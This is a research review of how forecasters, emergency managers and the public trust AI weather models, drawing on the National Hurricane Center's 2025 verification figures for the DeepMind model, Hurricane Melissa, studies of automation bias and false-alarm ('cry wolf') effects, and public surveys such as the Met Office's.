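The same research institute added 13 interviews about coastal fog. In 17 of the 29 interviews, the researchers called the prototype AI or machine learning, and in the other 12 they called it simply new guidance. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the label did not hurt forecasters' opinion of the product and made some more excited about it. This comparison shows the effect of the word "AI" but not of opacity, since the model was equally opaque under either name.

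Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) asked about opacity more directly in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, a survey of 133 forecasters, researchers and students at a 2021 event where participants try out experimental forecasting tools. Respondents judged AI products by much the same criteria as other products. If forecasters held opacity against AI in particular, the criteria should have differed more, so the result casts doubt on the common explanation among researchers that AI's complexity causes forecasters' apparent reluctance to adopt it. However, people who attend such an event are probably more open to new tools than their colleagues, and the survey recorded opinions, not use.

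### The National Hurricane Center's first season with AI models

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real-time operations in 2025, according to the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The most successful was an ensemble from Google DeepMind. Two of the company's researchers had visited the center that March (Meares, 2025, *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*).

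Every six hours, the center forecasts a storm's position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with its best reconstruction of what each storm did. The table gives the average errors for 2025, with the official forecast first and the average of the DeepMind ensemble second. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 km) and wind errors in knots. Bold type marks where DeepMind had the smaller error.

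| Lead time | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | **20.4 / 19.6** | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 hours | **31.1 / 26.4** | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 36 hours | **41.9 / 34.8** | **35.2 / 34.5** | **11.7 / 11.2** | 9.3 / 10.0 |
| 48 hours | **49.2 / 41.4** | **41.1 / 38.7** | **13.1 / 12.3** | 10.3 / 11.5 |
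| 60 hours | **62.2 / 50.8** | **46.7 / 42.0** | **14.1 / 13.5** | 10.1 / 12.8 |
| 72 hours | **81.4 / 66.5** | **52.6 / 45.3** | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 hours | **113.9 / 111.7** | **77.8 / 56.7** | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 / 173.1 | **111.9 / 87.3** | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's for Atlantic storms three days ahead, and 27% lower for eastern Pacific storms four days ahead. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic, but less accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because the DeepMind forecasts were not yet available.

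The forecasters could consult DeepMind's output while preparing the official forecast, so comparing the two does not test people against a machine. Their Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's, but they couldn't have known that during its first season.

The National Hurricane Center and Google DeepMind have both described the results generously. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model, but the center's own figures show that this was not true of track accuracy in 2025. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) cites the same figures as showing that its model was the best individual one for both track and intensity, but physics-based hurricane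 models were better at forecasting eastern Pacific winds 60 hours or more ahead.

#### Hurricane Melissa

In October 2025, Melissa was a weak storm drifting through the Caribbean. Conventional models differed on whether it would stay fairly weak and reach Haiti or intensify and head for Jamaica. According to Google DeepMind, its model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead, and nearly 100% three days ahead.

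Brad Reinhart, a senior specialist at the center, describes the official forecasts in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, the center forecast that they would reach 125 knots (Category 4) over western Jamaica. The forecast it made a day later missed the storm's landfall position by only 11 nautical miles. It gave Jamaica nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. Melissa struck on 28 October with winds of 160 knots. The preliminary death toll was 93, including 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti.

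Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts for Melissa. But five days ahead they departed from its output, forecasting Category 4 when the model already favoured Category 5. Up to four days ahead, the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than those of every model the center consulted, including DeepMind's.

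Nobody knows what the center would have forecast without the AI model, so it is hard to say how much the model changed the outcome. The forecasters also had physics-based hurricane models, satellite data and measurements from aircraft. Hogsett calls Melissa just one example and says that traditional models did better in other cases. In an interview carried by KION, he said that performance over a whole season matters more, and a Google DeepMind representative made a similar point.

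#### Preliminary results for 2026

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary results from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. They cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, up to 6 September. DeepMind again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model, and its five-day errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones. Its wind forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, but the best wind guidance came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases. The final figures may differ because almost three months of the season remained.

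### Relying on a model nobody can explain

In WUSF's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Franklin called DeepMind's model the best guidance of 2025 and also said that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster". Hogsett says that research to help forecasters understand why a model gave its answer is still under way, and he expects a more complete account in a few years. DeepMind's developers can't fully explain their model's accuracy either, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls the reason for it an open research question. The model's grid points are 28 km apart, and meteorologists had thought that accurate wind forecasts needed much finer detail.

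The center's forecasters therefore came to rely on the model before anyone could explain it. This is strong evidence that opacity alone doesn't stop experts from relying on AI. It is weaker evidence that a track record was enough, because the forecasters had more than results to go on. The center's staff had worked with the developers, and several forecasters interviewed by Cains and colleagues trusted a prototype more because people with forecasting experience had helped build it. The center's forecasters could also compare each DeepMind forecast with other models and the latest observations, and they were free to ignore it. An emergency manager with only one opaque flood model lacks these safeguards.

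Hurricane forecasters also find out quickly whether a model was right. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts and 298 eastern Pacific ones in 2025, and could check each of them within five days. Flood forecasters on a single river have far fewer chances to check a model. Forecasters can substitute experience with a model for an understanding of how it works only if they gain that experience fast enough, and even then most of it comes from ordinary storms.

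A good record is also a reason to trust only that model on that task. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model was about as promising as DeepMind's on hurricane tracks, but Local 10 reports that the ECMWF model's wind forecasts were worse than a simple estimate based on past storms. A forecaster who relied on them because they trusted AI models in general, or because this one forecast tracks well, would have badly underestimated the winds.

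### Relying too little and relying too much

Forecasters can go wrong by ignoring a good model or by accepting a bad forecast from it. Psychologists call the second error automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without looking for evidence that it is wrong, or despite such evidence.

A 2024 trial gives some evidence of the first error in weather forecasting. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes how forecasters and researchers rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the most popular AI model, best on four. The ratings favoured the GFS more often than objective scores did. McGovern suggests that participants liked the GFS's more realistic detail. This doesn't prove that they undervalued the AI models, because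 such detail can be useful even when it lowers the score, and nobody in the trial had to issue a warning.

Experiments outside meteorology show that seeing an algorithm's track record can make people less willing to rely on it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either an algorithm's predictions or a person's, on subjects such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They seem to have forgiven an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. The center's forecasters may have avoided this reaction because they judge models by average errors over many storms, but a forecaster who remembers one dramatic failure may still lose trust in a model.

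The best-known evidence of automation bias comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task. No comparable experiment has yet established how often weather forecasters show this bias, and the size of the effect may not carry over to them because the participants were not professional forecasters. But a forecaster whose guidance shows no danger is in much the same position as a participant whose aid failed to point out an event.

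The forecasters in the 29 interviews worried about over-reliance, especially the use of AI outside the conditions it was built for. They also described time pressure that could cause it. One sometimes wanted to know more about what went into a product but had no time to find out during major storms. Another was happy to learn as much as possible about a model, but not while issuing warnings. Under this pressure, forecasters have to rely on the trust they formed beforehand.

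A better model can make automation bias worse. If a model goes badly wrong on one shift in 200, a forecaster who works 200 shifts a year will see about one such failure a year. She comes to see checking as a waste of time because it turns up no serious failure on her other shifts.

Several forecasters in the study by Cains and colleagues trusted a prototype because its output looked like what they would have expected. Checking output against experience is a sensible way to catch errors, but it can also lead a forecaster to reject a correct forecast that looks extreme. Before Hurricane Melissa, a forecast that a 40-knot storm would reach Category 5 within days could easily have seemed implausible.

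### Depending on a company's model

An agency that receives only a company's forecasts can score them, but it can't rerun the model on an old storm, leave out a satellite's data to see what changes, or apply explanation methods that need access to the network. Unless the company discloses its training data, the agency also can't tell whether a good forecast of a past storm was a real test of the model.

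In the Hurricane Center's case, access to the model has improved. A referee for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet and colleagues, 2026), the scientific paper on the model, noted that the code supplied for review was only "high-level". When the paper appeared in August 2026, Google released the code and weights of the model that had run during the 2025 season and of a later version, so other researchers can now test both. The release did not include WeatherNext 3, which Google was running experimentally that September, so outsiders can inspect the older versions more closely than the newest one.

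The people who evaluated the model are not fully independent of it. The paper's co-authors include Hogsett and Franklin, as well as Cangialosi and Martinez, who helped write the center's verification report. This overlap matters more for judgements that are harder to check, such as how much the model contributed to the Melissa forecast. It is no reason to doubt the error figures, because anyone with the forecasts and the storm positions can recalculate them.

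#### When the model changes

A track record belongs to a particular version of a model. Google put the later version into operation in October 2025, the month of Hurricane Melissa. If the center's guidance switched to it then, the season's results mix two versions. For 2026, Google also increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. Most such changes probably improve the model, but better average results can hide worse forecasts for one kind of storm. Forecasters who learned to correct the old version's errors may also keep correcting for errors the new version doesn't make.

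ECMWF's model has the same problem in reverse. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction for the weak winds, which cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The model's poor record therefore no longer reflects its performance, but there is not yet a good record for the corrected version. So far, the correction applies only to the single forecast, while hurricane forecasters mainly use the ensemble.

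An agency can ask the developer to run each new version on past storms before switching to it. Google, for example, tested its cyclone model on storms from 2023 and 2024. But if the developer later adds those years to the training data, their storms can no longer serve as a test, and the agency has to wait for new ones.

#### When the model is late or withdrawn

Cangialosi and colleagues report that forecasts from some AI models did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use in 2025. A company might also raise its prices, change its priorities or stop providing forecasts. With the published weights, an agency could keep running the last version itself. That wouldn't take much computing power, since the model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. NOAA already has this kind of control over its AI ensemble because it retrained GraphCast itself.

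The agency would usually still need a physics-based model to provide the starting estimate, and forecasters who know how to work without the AI. Both are easy to lose if a government decides, after several good seasons, that it no longer needs to pay for them.

### Running the new model beside the old one

Parallel running lets an agency test a model on live weather before anyone depends on it. The new model receives the same observations and must meet the same deadlines as the old one, but forecasters keep basing their warnings on the old one. The agency saves every forecast from both models, records which ones were late or missing, and compares the two sets at the end of the season.

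Testing a model on live forecasts has two advantages over testing it on past storms. The model can't have trained on weather that hasn't happened yet, and the agency discovers practical faults, such as a missing data feed. A comparison between two models has to use the same occasions for both, because a model that was unavailable for the hardest storms would otherwise look better than it is. The Hurricane Center follows this rule in its verification, and compares only models that were available for at least two-thirds of its forecasts.

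The center's introduction of AI only partly resembled parallel running. Hogsett describes testing with partners before any operational use, then a season of experimentation in which forecasters began using the models as they gained experience. That let them benefit from DeepMind's forecasts for Melissa, which a strict parallel run would have kept out of the official forecast, but nobody can now separate the forecasters' skill from the model's. An agency could separate the two by having forecasters write down a forecast before they see the new model's output and revise it afterwards. If their revisions made the forecast worse on days when the model was wrong, the agency would have direct evidence of automation bias.

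The center's comparison for the Atlantic covered one season, with at most 11 storms. If two models were equally good, the new one would still do better on eight or more of 11 storms about 11% of the time, and on nine or more about 3% of the time. Nine wins would therefore be fair evidence that the new model was better on average, but little evidence of how well it would forecast the rare storm that matters most.

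Parallel running also gives forecasters the personal experience they asked for in the interviews. One described gaining it informally, by going back to a new tool after a storm and checking whether it would have helped. If an agency repeats the parallel run after every major update, its forecasters can relearn the model's weaknesses before they rely on it for a warning.

### From forecasters to emergency managers

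An emergency manager usually acts on the official forecast rather than on any one model. She may trust that forecast because the office issuing it has served her well for years. Her trust then extends to a new AI model the office uses, even though it isn't based on the model's own performance. If the model fails, the office may lose some of that trust. The National Hurricane Center does disclose part of what it relies on. WUSF reports that the center mentioned the DeepMind model in many of its public forecast discussions, particularly during Hurricane Melissa.

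The evidence on how trust passes along the chain from model to officials is anecdotal. The Hurricane Center provides forecasts for nearly 30 countries, and Google DeepMind writes that its early forecasts for Melissa gave Jamaica's weather service unprecedented time to prepare. Evan Thompson, who heads that service, says in the same article that early evacuation saves lives and livelihoods. His remarks don't show whether officials in Jamaica trusted the AI model, the Hurricane Center or their own weather service, or whether they knew an AI model was involved.

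Forecasters also adjust the model's output to make it easier to act on. A storm's predicted path can shift back and forth with each new model run, and a manager who ordered an evacuation after one run might want to cancel it after the next. The center therefore changes its forecast gradually and, as Local 10 explains, knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. In Franklin's judgement, the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

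For a manager, that steadiness may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. The center issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive. At that lead time, DeepMind's average advantage on Atlantic tracks in 2025 was about 8 nautical miles, a difference that would rarely change which towns have to evacuate. But if the model's jump turns out to be right, a forecast that follows it slowly leaves people fewer hours to evacuate.

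Managers can also bypass the forecasters, because Google publishes its cyclone predictions on a website called Weather Lab. The site refers users to their national weather service for official warnings, but a manager who watches it will see a new track before the Hurricane Center has decided whether to trust it.

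## What false alarms and missed events do to public response

The "cry wolf" hypothesis is that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz developed it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. The full hypothesis has four steps: a resident notices that the predicted event did not happen, blames whoever issued the warning, trusts that source less, and stays where she is at the next warning. She may not notice the false alarm if nobody tells her that the tornado never formed. She may also lose trust in the forecasters but still go down to the cellar because she has children in the house.

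Most of the evidence comes from field studies of tornado warnings in the United States, where about three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms. Human forecasters issued the warnings in all these studies, so the studies can't show directly how people respond to AI errors.

### Evidence from tornadoes

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for the strength of each tornado and how much advance warning people had. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The increase may not be due to false alarms, because areas with many of them may be more dangerous for other reasons. The casualty figures also don't show whether the victims had heard a warning or why they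 had not sheltered.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning between 2008 and 2010. They asked people what they had done in response. Their estimates imply that where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. If 60% of people acted in the county with the lower ratio, about 55% would act in the other. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

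Trainor and colleagues call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but they urge caution. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the estimate depends on differences among 17 places rather than 804 people. Some of those places had a violent tornado and others had none, and the analysis did not account for this. The response rate was only 11%.

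The people interviewed had little idea how often warnings were wrong. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50%. After allowing for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the official ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, and that this impression did not predict whether they acted. This is hard to reconcile with the four steps. People may get into the habit of responding less without ever forming a view of the warnings' accuracy, or the counties may have differed in some way that the analysis missed.

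In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) compared a large regional survey with the National Weather Service's records. As Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) summarise the results, people in places with higher false alarm ratios perceived more false alarms, those who perceived more of them trusted the service less, and those who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning.

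*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) is the main challenge to the hypothesis. It reports four online surveys with 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states. The official false alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged about 87%, but participants' estimates averaged 39% and did not correlate with it. The official ratio also did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past tornado warning.

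The standard errors that Lim and colleagues published limit how large the effect could be. They imply, at 95% confidence, that a ratio ten points higher lowers the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. The corresponding range for Trainor and colleagues is about 6% to 29%, so the two sets of results barely overlap. However, Lim and colleagues asked about warnings that people might have received long before, and memory may have blurred the differences between counties.

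Surprisingly, Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-point increase in the perceived false alarm rate. So were people who thought the alerts were more accurate. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice both the errors and the successes, and also take shelter more often. They note that an earlier study of Nebraska undergraduates found instead that those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

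### A controlled experiment

Surveys can't separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms directly, using a road-salting game much like the one Roulston and colleagues used to test the cost-loss rule. Students saw 60 nightly forecasts, and a freeze followed 18 of them. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A decision aid advised salting when the chance of a freeze was above a threshold, which differed between groups.

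| Threshold for advice to salt | Times advised | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change compliance or decision quality. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants, and LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against the effect, but only the results for slight reductions support that reading.

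The last column of the table shows that advice at the 10% threshold was almost as good as at 20%, so students probably made poorer decisions at 10% because they ignored it. At 40%, the advice was poor because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

### Why the results differ

Students in the experiment saw the outcome of every forecast, whereas many people outside the laboratory never learn whether a warning was right. Trainor and colleagues point out that the weather service has no means of telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. Most of these results would fit if errors had a moderate effect on people who see all of them and a small or inconsistent effect on people who see few, though this would not explain the large differences in casualties.

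The public also counts false alarms differently from the weather service. The service counts a tornado warning as a hit if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area while the warning is in force. A family 15 km from the tornado may see only rain and conclude that the warning was wrong. Another family may lose part of its roof to a storm that never produced a tornado and consider the warning justified, even though the service records a false alarm. People may also count sirens as alarms. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the weather service found that frequent siren activations had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

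When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not develop, and 35% described a warning without good cause. A few in the second group said the forecasters had lied. Another 7% described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said false alarms do not exist. Two people can therefore receive the same warning and disagree about whether the forecasters did anything wrong.

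False alarms seem to anger few people. Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel during a tornado warning and after it turns out to be a false alarm. On a five-point scale, relief rose by 1.6 points and gratitude by 1.4, while anger hardly changed. If few people blame the forecasters, the second step of the cry-wolf hypothesis will often fail.

Finally, the studies measured different responses. Ripberger and colleagues asked people what they intended to do about a hypothetical warning. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent real one, though Demuth and colleagues mistakenly describe those answers as intentions too. People's stated intentions can also be mixed. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act,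 and 44% said they would be more critical. Looking for more information could be fatal a few minutes before a tornado, though it may be harmless two days before a hurricane.

### Missed events

Misses damage trust as well. Lim and colleagues report that Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and misses both lowered trust in the weather service and the intention to respond. A miss is also harder to overlook than a false alarm, because a tornado that strikes without warning leaves wreckage and makes the news. But there is little evidence on what people do after a miss. Only one of the 17 events that Trainor and colleagues studied was a miss, a tornado in the Bronx, and they completed just 17 interviews for it.

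Laboratory research on automated alarms suggests that false alarms and missed events affect behaviour differently. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave people a tracking task and an automated aid meant to alert them to system failures. When the aid missed failures, people mainly became less willing to trust its silence, so they checked the instruments more themselves. When it raised false alarms, they responded less to its alerts and also trusted its silence less, and their overall performance suffered more.

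Residents can't respond to a miss in the same way, because they have no instruments to check. Someone who no longer assumes she is safe when no siren sounds might watch the sky or leave home whenever the weather looks bad, which takes time but may save her life. Or she might ignore later sirens too. The earlier compliance example left out this effect, and these studies give no figure for it.

Agencies still have to choose between the two errors. The Christian Science Monitor reports that, after the deadly tornado season of 2011, US forecasters concentrated on reducing false alarms. The share of tornado warnings that were false fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but forecasters also detected fewer of the storms. Lim and colleagues instead advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, because they found no clear sign that false alarms make the public complacent.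 That advice is reasonable for the occasional borderline case, but their data don't show what would happen if an agency lowered its threshold everywhere and issued twice as many warnings.

### What can limit the damage

Giving the probability along with the warning has the best experimental support. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, it improved compliance and the quality of decisions, whereas a slight reduction in false alarms improved neither. The current US tornado warning outlines an area on a map but doesn't give the probability of a tornado. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared this warning with five versions showing probabilities. People who saw the probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more, but colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

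Giving a probability probably helps because people then know in advance that the event may not happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a tornado and none comes, the forecast wasn't obviously wrong. But 30% can sound too low to act on. In a related salting experiment at the University of Washington, students who saw probabilities made better decisions overall, but when the chance of a freeze was only just high enough to justify salting, they salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. This is a reason to give a recommendation as well as a probability. Bolton and Katok found that giving both in their cost-loss game captured most of the benefits of each.

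Agencies are often advised to explain afterwards why an event did not occur, but this advice has less evidence behind it. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness by agencies can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust in the message and its source. None of the tornado studies tested this. An explanation might persuade some people that a warning they thought baseless was reasonable, but in the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, how people defined a false alarm did not reliably predict whether they acted.

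Whether an explanation helps may depend on what it explains. In another of the Washington experiments, 169 students played the salting game. Some received only advice, while others also received an explanation of either the cost-loss calculation behind it or why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation raised trust or improved decisions. This is evidence against the idea that people distrust advice mainly because they can't see how it was produced, although the students had little at stake.

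In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. But knowing the reason raised their trust even when that trust was unwarranted. An agency that explains a false alarm should therefore also say how likely the same mistake is to happen again, or the explanation may lead people to trust an unreliable system.

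Warning a smaller area reduces the number of people who take shelter unnecessarily. Suppose a tornado damages 10 km² and the warning covers a county of 2,000 km². The warning officially counts as a hit, but 99.5% of the warned area escapes damage. If forecasters can narrow the warning to 600 km² around the storm's path, the average resident of the county receives 70% fewer warnings, but 98.3% of the warned area still escapes damage. Smaller areas spare people many interruptions without making a warning feel much more accurate to those who receive it. They also leave less room for error if the storm turns, so some false alarms may become misses. Trainor and colleagues list the effect of more geographically precise warnings as a question for further research.

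### Do people forgive machines less?

These findings apply to AI warnings only if people notice AI errors about as often as they notice a forecaster's and react to them similarly. If AI only provides guidance to forecasters, residents hear the same siren as before and may not know that a model was involved, so their response should depend mainly on whether the AI changes the number and kind of errors. If they know that a machine issued the warning, they may judge its mistakes differently.

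Like the betting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, several other studies suggest that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017), Prahl and Van Swol gave people forecasting advice and told them it came from either a person or a computer. Overall, people used the two about equally, but after one piece of bad advice they reduced their use of the computer's advice more. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger, Adam and colleagues likewise found no difference in how people treated unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but a difference appeared once people had seen them err. It disappeared when the advisers visibly improved with experience.

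People may also expect more of a machine at first. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The participants had not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes. A new AI warning service could therefore begin with more trust than its record justifies and lose it quickly after the first conspicuous false alarm.

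Other experiments found that people are more lenient towards machines. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told consumers that a company had caused harm through either an algorithm's error or a person's. Consumers judged the company less harshly for the algorithm's error because they held the algorithm less responsible. The leniency shrank when the algorithm seemed more human or used machine learning, as AI weather models do. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the person, but when only one had, they blamed that one more.

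The two groups of experiments measured different steps of the cry-wolf hypothesis, with the lenient results concerning blame and the harsh ones concerning whether people keep using the advice. The same person may hold nobody responsible for a computer's false flood alarm, since the computer did not intend harm, and still ignore the next alarm because she expects the computer to repeat its mistake. Forecasters who lose public trust can apologise and promise to do better. For an AI system, the results of Berger and colleagues suggest that an agency should demonstrate the improvement, for example by showing that the new version would not have issued the false alarm.

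None of these experiments involved a real hazard, and most tested inaccurate estimates rather than false alarms and misses. A direct test would give all participants the same series of warnings, with the same false alarms and misses, tell half the participants that a forecaster issued the warnings and the other half that an AI model did, and record who acts on the next warning.

An AI system's failure could reduce trust in other AI systems, even if people judge individual machines no more harshly than individual humans. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants that people generalise more from one government AI system's failure to other AI systems than from one official's failure to other officials. They attribute this to a belief that AI systems are much alike. If this holds for hazard warnings, a false alarm from one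 country's earthquake system could reduce public trust in another country's flood service, even if that service has a good record.

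## What the public thinks of forecasts and alerts made by AI

Few people have knowingly relied on an AI weather forecast, so surveys on the subject mostly record what people expect of one. Researchers can learn a little more from experiments that change only whether people believe a person or an AI wrote a message.

### The Met Office survey

The Met Office asked more than 6,000 UK adults about the physics-based forecasts they already receive and about forecasts that AI might produce in future. Respondents rated how confident they would be in using each kind for everyday and high-stakes decisions. They also rated how accurate they thought each kind was for daily and severe weather. Edward Pope, a Met Office scientist, led the study, which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing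 methods* and *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* give the main results:

| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Would be confident using them for decisions | about 80% | about 40% |
| Think they are accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | under 1% | about 20% |

The Met Office reports the same rounded confidence figures for everyday and important decisions, so respondents may have been giving a general opinion of each method rather than thinking about a particular decision.

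TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* gives higher figures from the same survey. It reports that 87.7% were confident in physics-based forecasts and 49.4% in AI ones, including 30% and 11% respectively who were "very confident". The article doesn't specify which survey question these figures come from. They may cover only one kind of decision or leave out some respondents, but the gap of 38 points is close to the 40-point gap in the lower figures.

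The gap in perceived accuracy between AI and physics-based forecasts is 33 points, and about a third of it comes from people who had no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% thought AI forecasts would be accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, a gap of 23 points.

People may act on an AI warning even if they report low confidence in a survey. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those had acted on it, or about 93% of everyone in the area. That is well above the 80% who say they would be confident using a physics-based forecast. The two surveys asked different questions, and people may overstate what they did in a heatwave. Even so, the share who would act on an AI warning could be much higher than 40%.

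### Is the public's scepticism rational?

Pope calls the result "rational scepticism". He thinks it is reasonable for people to be unsure, because the public has decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. The large share of "don't know" answers fits his interpretation.

Pope has studied how experience could change users' beliefs about a forecast's accuracy. The size of the change can depend on how firmly people hold those beliefs, as an invented example shows. Two people both expect an AI forecast to be right half the time. The first holds this view weakly, as if she had seen two forecasts, one of them right. The second holds it firmly, as if he had seen 20, ten of them right. Both then see ten new forecasts, of which eight are right. If they add these to their earlier experience, her estimate rises to 9/12, or 75%, and his to 18/30, or 60%. Likewise,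 people who answered "don't know" may come to trust AI forecasts after one good season, while convinced sceptics would take longer. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, which could show whether this happens.

The survey can't show whether inexperience or opacity is the cause, because it compared a familiar physics-based forecast with an unfamiliar AI one. In a new survey, researchers could separate the two by also asking people about a new physics-based model and an AI model that has performed well for ten years.

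Respondents may also have been rating the Met Office itself rather than its physics-based methods. The Met Office reports that over 80% of the public trust it, which is close to the share who are confident in physics-based forecasts. Almost all respondents felt able to rate the accuracy of those forecasts, but the survey doesn't show whether they relied on scientists to understand the physics.

Some people object to AI itself. Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI questions from WW25* summarises a survey of about 1,240 people on the use of AI for weather tasks. About two-thirds were slightly familiar or not at all familiar with AI in weather forecasting. When answering in their own words, about 50 people said they didn't know enough about AI and about 30 said they didn't trust it. One respondent wanted much more testing before anyone relied on AI for warnings, and wanted experts to vet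 each warning before release.

Chatbots are a useful comparison because they are also opaque and many people use them. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults. Between 63% and 70% said they at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbot information on subjects such as health, climate change and legal matters. The wording differs from the Met Office's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the British public doesn't reject everything that comes from an opaque AI system.

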